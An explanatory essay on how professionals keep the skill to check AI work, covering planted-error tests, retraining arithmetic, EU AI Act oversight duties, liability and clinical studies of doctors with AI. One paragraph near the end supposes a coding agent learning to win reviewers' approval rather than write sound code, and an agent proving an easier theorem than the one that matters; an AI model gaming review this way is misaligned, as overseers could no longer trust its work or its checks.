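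Repeating the test on recent work can also reveal that the checker has got worse, for instance because the company now writes a kind of software the checker handles badly. If the checker's score falls, the organisation knows, before anyone has declared a breakdown, that it has to rely more on its people.

Measuring how fast people lose skill is harder. In a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the reviewers' d′² of 2.71 has a standard error of about 0.8, so the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 1.1. An unpractised reviewer in Gan and Gan's example loses only 0.37 in a period. To reduce the standard error to half that loss, an organisation would need to average the results of about 38 reviewers. Each reviewer would need ten hours for each test, at three minutes a case.

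Few firms have 38 people who check the same kind of work. Smaller firms could share a set of cases through a professional body, or wait several years between tests so that any loss of skill has time to grow. Planting errors in everyday work takes less time, because reviewers are checking that work anyway. But it measures how well they check with the AI's help, unless the firm hides the AI's verdict for those cases.

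To find out which measures preserve skill, Gan and Gan suggest introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and periodically testing everyone without it. Researchers could also give extra training to some teams, chosen separately at random. If those teams kept their skill and the others lost it, the training would have worked.

Planted-error tests cost little compared with weekly practice, so a firm could run them even if its rivals didn't. The risk of bad results may deter firms from testing more than the cost does. A hospital might have to produce in court a record showing that its doctors miss half of the planted errors. But a firm with good results could show them to customers. Gan and Gan cite a model by Bauer (2026) in which preserved human skill, together with liability, signals competence in markets for expert services.

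### Why retraining may come too late

A firm could skip these measures and instead retrain its staff if the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's example of slow retraining, this works only if the staff already have 1.372 times the skill they need.

The figure comes from compounding the losses. If the breakdown starts in period 0, staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training first helps in period 4. An organisation that starts with exactly the skill it needs therefore has only 72.9 percent of it left in period 3.

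To have 1 left in period 3, it must start with an amount *S* for which

*S* × 0.9³ = 1

so *S* = 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372. The power is three because skill fades three times before the last period that the old skill has to cover. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to count, the organisation must start with 1 ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1) times what it needs.

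Skill here is measured in d′², so 37 percent more skill doesn't mean catching 37 percent more errors. Suppose the organisation's reviewers must catch half of all errors without its checker, while wrongly flagging 5 percent of sound cases. If they can only just do that when the breakdown begins, they will catch about 41 percent by period 3. To keep catching at least half throughout, they have to start at about 60 percent.

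The requirement grows quickly when training is slow or skill fades fast.

| Periods before retraining counts | 5% lost per period | 10% lost per period | 15% lost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 2.09 | 3.12 |
| 12 | 1.76 | 3.19 | 5.98 |

All these rates are hypothetical. The table also assumes that nothing renews skill in the meantime, which is too pessimistic if people relearn by checking work by hand during the breakdown. Trainees close to qualifying, a second tool, outside experts or stopping work until the checker is back would also help. The payments company can delay most software changes for a week, but a hospital can't delay an emergency scan.

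Extra checking skill looks like waste while the AI works, so it is easy for a manager looking for savings to cut. Rivals that don't maintain this skill will have lower costs until the AI fails. If they all depend on the same AI supplier, they will all need experienced reviewers at the same time, which will make hiring difficult.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many used in education, employment and medical devices. Because the Act applies to all firms, it could in principle stop them from cutting human checking to save money.

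Article 14 is mainly about design. It requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what the people in charge should be able to do: understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, decide not to use the output, override it and stop the system.

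Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Under the same article, this requirement does not limit an organisation's freedom to organise its own resources.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as education and employment, and a year later for AI built into regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules for education and employment will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, also gives the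 second date. A school that marks exams with AI would therefore probably be covered from 2027, and a hospital that uses AI to find polyps from 2028. The payments company's coding agent is probably not covered.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could cope without an automated component. A hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist as overseer in 2028 and still appear to comply in 2035, even if the radiologist had not read a scan unaided for years. A regulator might argue that the radiologist no longer had the "necessary competence", but the Act sets no number of hours, test or detection rate for deciding this.

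Article 14 is also weak on automation bias. It calls for people to remain aware of the tendency, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an overseer who has two seconds per line of code will not check it properly, even if they are aware of the bias.

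A separate duty on "AI literacy" has applied since February 2025, but Cooley says the 2026 changes reworded it so that organisations have less to prove. Either way, the duty wouldn't ensure that professionals can still check AI's work, because a radiologist can know a lot about AI and still have lost the ability to spot a faint cancer.

Technical standards might supply the missing detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest. A standard on oversight could require regular unaided tests, as the American reactor rules do.

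The official reason for the delay was the missing standards. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes how the politicians who approved it also presented the changes as simplification and as protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo considers the Act too demanding and thinks the delay only bought time. The episode suggests that governments feel competitive pressure too, which makes it harder for them to protect firms from it.

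### Liability, insurance and licences

Courts could make firms pay for the errors their reviewers miss, which would give firms a reason to maintain skill without prescribing how. In Gan and Gan's example with long breakdowns, an organisation that bears less than 3.4 percent of the harm never invests in skill. One that bears more has some reason to invest, but even full liability does not guarantee a fixed standard.

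Who in the organisation is liable also matters. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association wants doctors, AI developers and health organisations each to be accountable for their own part. This makes sense for practice time, because the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads unaided. If the radiologist alone is liable for a missed cancer, the hospital saves money by cutting practice and doesn't pay for the resulting mistakes.

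Insurers could charge lower premiums to hospitals whose staff pass tests without using AI. Managers would then notice the risk of a rare disaster as a yearly expense. An insurer that covers hundreds of hospitals sees more failures than any one of them does, but it would first need evidence that better test scores lead to fewer claims. Insurers also compete with each other, so one that required expensive tests might lose customers to one that didn't.

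Licensing would do the most to remove the advantage firms gain by cutting practice, because it applies to people wherever they work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor operator's licence lasts at most six years, and the operator must pass examinations and tests to renew it. The regulator can also suspend or revoke it. Doctors and many engineers already need licences, so their licensing bodies could add a test taken without AI. Every employer would then have to give staff time to prepare, and firms that train their staff would no longer be at a disadvantage to firms that leave training to others.

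Most programmers need no licence, and a company can have its code reviewed in another country, so pressure to maintain checking skill is more likely to come from customers than from regulators. A bank buying payment software could ask the supplier for the results of recent tests of how well its reviewers catch planted errors before signing a contract.

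## Whether human checking is still worth preserving

Unaided tests and practice hours are worthwhile only if human checking improves the work. In medicine, some people argue that it will soon make the work worse. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, contend that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed doctors at five mental tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatment. Once AI alone is consistently better, they argue, a doctor who tries to correct it will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work without a doctor in some areas by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

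Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in this. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association disagrees with them. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He is arguing about what patients want and does not answer the claim about accuracy.

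### Doctors, AI, and doctors using AI

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the Harvard-led study of o1-preview, supports the claim about accuracy. One of its tests used the written records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the full o1 model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 percent for two senior doctors. By the time the patients were admitted, the model had reached 81.6 percent and the doctors 78.9 and 69.7 percent, which reduced the model's lead over the better doctor from nine patients to two.

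Newer models overtook o1 long ago, so AI's lead is probably larger now. But the emergency test compared AI with doctors working alone. Trials with GPT-4, an even older model, also tested doctors who used the AI.

| Task | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, with a chatbot to use as they liked | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Diagnosis, with a structured exchange of views | 87% | 82–85% | 75% |
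| Treatment and next steps | 42% | 41% | 34% |

The top row shows the result that opponents of human review cite most. However, the doctors in that trial chose what to ask the chatbot, so they weren't reviewing a finished AI diagnosis. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the same cases with 70 clinicians. Its system had the doctor and the AI each give a diagnosis, then listed where they disagreed. This closed most of the gap with AI alone. The remaining difference could be chance, but there was also no sign that the doctors had improved on the AI.

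Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, summarised by Margondai and colleagues, found that the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

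Two reviews of clinical studies, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that human-AI teams seldom do better than whichever partner does better alone. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

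Most of these studies used written cases, and a better answer to a written case may not make anyone healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. But some trials with real patients favour AI. In one that Medical Economics describes, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care.

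Adam Rodman, a senior author on the o1-preview study, told Narang (2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*) that the most obvious use for the technology is to spot when a doctor may be going wrong. If AI does the checking, the doctor still makes the diagnosis and keeps practising that skill. But the hospital gives up some of the time AI could save, which it may be unwilling to do if it is short-staffed or hard-pressed.

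### When an override lowers accuracy

A reviewer can correct an AI's errors but can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 1,000 patients and is right about 920. A doctor who corrects half of the 80 errors adds 40 correct diagnoses. If she changes more than 40 of the 920 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, her review makes the results worse overall.

In general, if *a* is the AI's accuracy, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, review raises accuracy only when

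*d* × (1 − *a*) > *f* × *a*

The better the AI, the fewer false alarms the reviewer can afford.

| AI's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected at a 50% detection rate | Highest false-alarm rate before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 150 | 21.4% |
| 92% | 80 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

Very few professionals could keep their false alarms below 0.5 percent, so the calculation is a strong argument against letting one person overrule a very accurate system. But it assumes that every false alarm leads to a wrong answer. When the programmer at the payments company rejects a sound change, the change is only delayed. A hospital can get similar protection by sending disagreements to a second doctor or ordering another test. The calculation also counts all errors equally, but preventing one death may justify several needless tests.

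People's tendency to distrust algorithms makes matters worse. According to Medical Economics, about 75 percent of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. Emanuel and colleagues add that doctors' skills are likely to decline as they use AI. This decline could equally be an argument for more practice, since better-practised reviewers catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

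Reviewers may also learn when to overrule the AI. Nine primary care physicians in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) saw AI advice after making their own plans. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1 percent of familiar cases but only 7.5 percent of specialist ones, so they seem to have trusted their own judgment more in areas they knew well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found tentative signs that people and AI did better together when the people got feedback on whether their answers were right.

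Hospitals often lack that feedback. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists sometimes diagnosed patients with a lung clot that the AI had not reported. Among those who had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54 percent of cases that there was no clot. The first radiologist may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

### Skills that professions have dropped

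The surgeon Chehade had worried that younger colleagues would not know how to open an abdomen. He said in Tanner's report that the loss of this skill mattered less than he had feared because, over the next 15 or 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many complications of keyhole and robotic operations without open surgery.

This is one surgeon's recollection, without figures on patient outcomes. It suggests that a profession can drop a backup skill once something else can serve as the backup. In the meantime, older colleagues could presumably still open an abdomen. A keyhole surgeon also still operates, and so maintains their knowledge of anatomy and of what can go wrong. A programmer who approves AI-written code all day may have no comparable practice.

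Evidence on earlier technologies in education and daily life is also fairly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. In another meta-analysis, covering more than 400,000 older adults, people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though failing memory may also lead people to give up their devices. But regular users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which declined faster over three years.

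Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI might do more harm than earlier tools because it can decide what to calculate, a choice that pupils with calculators still have to make themselves.

Skills that look obsolete can also turn out to be useful, as slide-rule methods did in the redesign of the Sleipner platform. It was enough that some of the firm's engineers still knew them.

### Proofs that a machine can check

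In some fields, software can check AI's work more reliably than any person. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of certain lattice systems. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check.

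An author using Lean has to spell out every definition and step. A small, well-tested program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and no reviewer has to stay alert through thousands of lines.

Lean can't determine whether the theorem is the one that matters. The new attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, and people urgently needed to know whether it endangered the encryption they were adopting. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but that it will probably improve. The panel had to understand both the theorem and the standards to reach that conclusion.

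The payments company could have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose an AI system proves that its code never charges the same request twice. If the code gives each repeated request a new number, the theorem is true but customers still pay twice for one order. Someone who has traced a double charge is more likely to notice that the theorem should have been about orders instead of requests. But one well-chosen theorem can cover thousands of later changes, so the company might need only a few people with that experience.

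Structural engineers could use software to prove that every wall in a design satisfies the building code's formula. At Sleipner such a proof would have been valid but useless, because the formula greatly overstated the strength of the wall that failed. In medicine, software can check that a dose is within its limits or that two drugs don't interact, but nobody can state "this patient has pneumonia" as a theorem about the patient's records. Software can verify the algebra in a teacher's worksheet, but it can't prove that the worksheet suits the class.

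### When two AI systems miss the same error

Where no proof is possible, a second AI system can review the first one's work. This helps more when the two make different mistakes. If each misses 10 errors in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, about one error will get past both. If the second misses half of the errors the first missed, five will. Vaccaro and colleagues, who used AI agents to collect the studies for their meta-analysis, had a model from a different family audit the work. The two models mostly agreed, but the researchers warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

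People can still contribute when they are less accurate than the AI, because the two can make different errors. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people and AI made systematically different errors on written cases in one study. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* reports that combining one clinician's diagnoses with one model's was more accurate than using either alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with AI improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, though it tested older and weaker models than those now in use.

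The benefit depends on people and AI forming their views separately. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it had seen the doctor's list, and in 3 percent when it had not. The doctor's list apparently influenced the AI's. People who learned their profession from AI output may likewise repeat its mistakes, which would make them less useful as a second opinion.

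Developers also can't yet ensure that an AI system pursues the goals they intend (the *alignment* problem). A coding agent rewarded whenever its changes pass review might learn to win approval instead of writing sound code. A reviewing model trained in a similar way could have the same fault, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the code is sound. A human reviewer is somewhat more independent, but can also be fooled by code that looks finished. It is harder to get an invalid proof past the proof checker Lean, but an agent could still prove an easier theorem than the one that matters.

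### Breakdowns and responsibility

Human skill is one form of insurance against an AI breakdown, and the economic models explain why an organisation might maintain too little of it. A contract with a second AI supplier is another form, and may be cheaper for an ordinary outage, but it is less useful in unfamiliar cases that every AI model gets wrong. Mass General Brigham describes a study in which AI models were good at naming a final diagnosis, but more than 80 percent of the time failed to give a suitable list of possibilities earlier in the case. This result is hard to reconcile with o1's lead at triage, and may reflect stricter scoring.

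Checking cases one at a time is a poor way to find some failures. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. A later audit of 38,455 past hospital stays showed that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had not recognised this in years of use because they saw one alert at a time.

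But an audit needs correct answers to compare with the AI's, and in much of medicine these come from skilled people. Brodeur and colleagues relied on doctors to score the emergency diagnoses, and even they gave matching scores only 54 percent of the time. A profession that had lost the skill would struggle to tell whether its AI was still accurate.

Someone also has to answer for the harm when AI is wrong, but it need not be a person who checked the case, because the law can hold a company responsible for a machine. Sánchez cites a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system screened for eye disease without a specialist reading the images, and found 87.2 percent of cases. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel want regulators to license autonomous medical AI much as they license doctors, Axios reports. Regulators would still need people who could judge whether a system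 deserved its licence.

### Which skills to keep

Reviewing every case and preserving the skill to do so are separate decisions. A hospital could stop its doctors from overruling a very accurate AI system and still keep several who can diagnose without it, to test the AI and take over if it gets worse. Whether a skill is worth preserving depends mainly on how fast harm follows an error, what else would catch the error, and how long people would need to relearn the skill.

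| Decision | When it makes sense | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in everyone who does the job | Harm would come before help could arrive, or people need the skill to learn and direct the rest of the work | Recovering an aircraft from a stall; noticing that a figure is implausible |
| Keep it in a few specialists | The need is rare and can wait, or someone must set standards and test the AI | Calculating the shear in a wall by hand; reading mammograms unaided to audit an AI system |
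| Let it go | Something else reliably catches the errors, or mistakes are obvious and cheap to correct | Remembering the exact syntax of a programming language |

Open surgery shows why the time available matters. If a patient is bleeding during a keyhole operation, a surgeon in another city cannot arrive in time to help. The hospital may not need every surgeon to be able to open an abdomen, but it always needs one nearby who can.

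A firm that relies on specialists to check AI's work also needs more than one, because the best-trained person may leave, as happened at the Finnish accounting company. Specialists need to work regularly without AI, and successors need to be learning to do the same. Small firms could share specialists through a professional body, provided that the firms don't all need them at the same time.

An organisation can use seeded errors to find out whether a skill belongs in the last row. If practised reviewers still change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, and sending disagreements for a further check doesn't help, it should stop the reviews. Margondai and colleagues recommend automating such work openly. The payments company, for example, would stop telling its customers that a programmer has checked every change.
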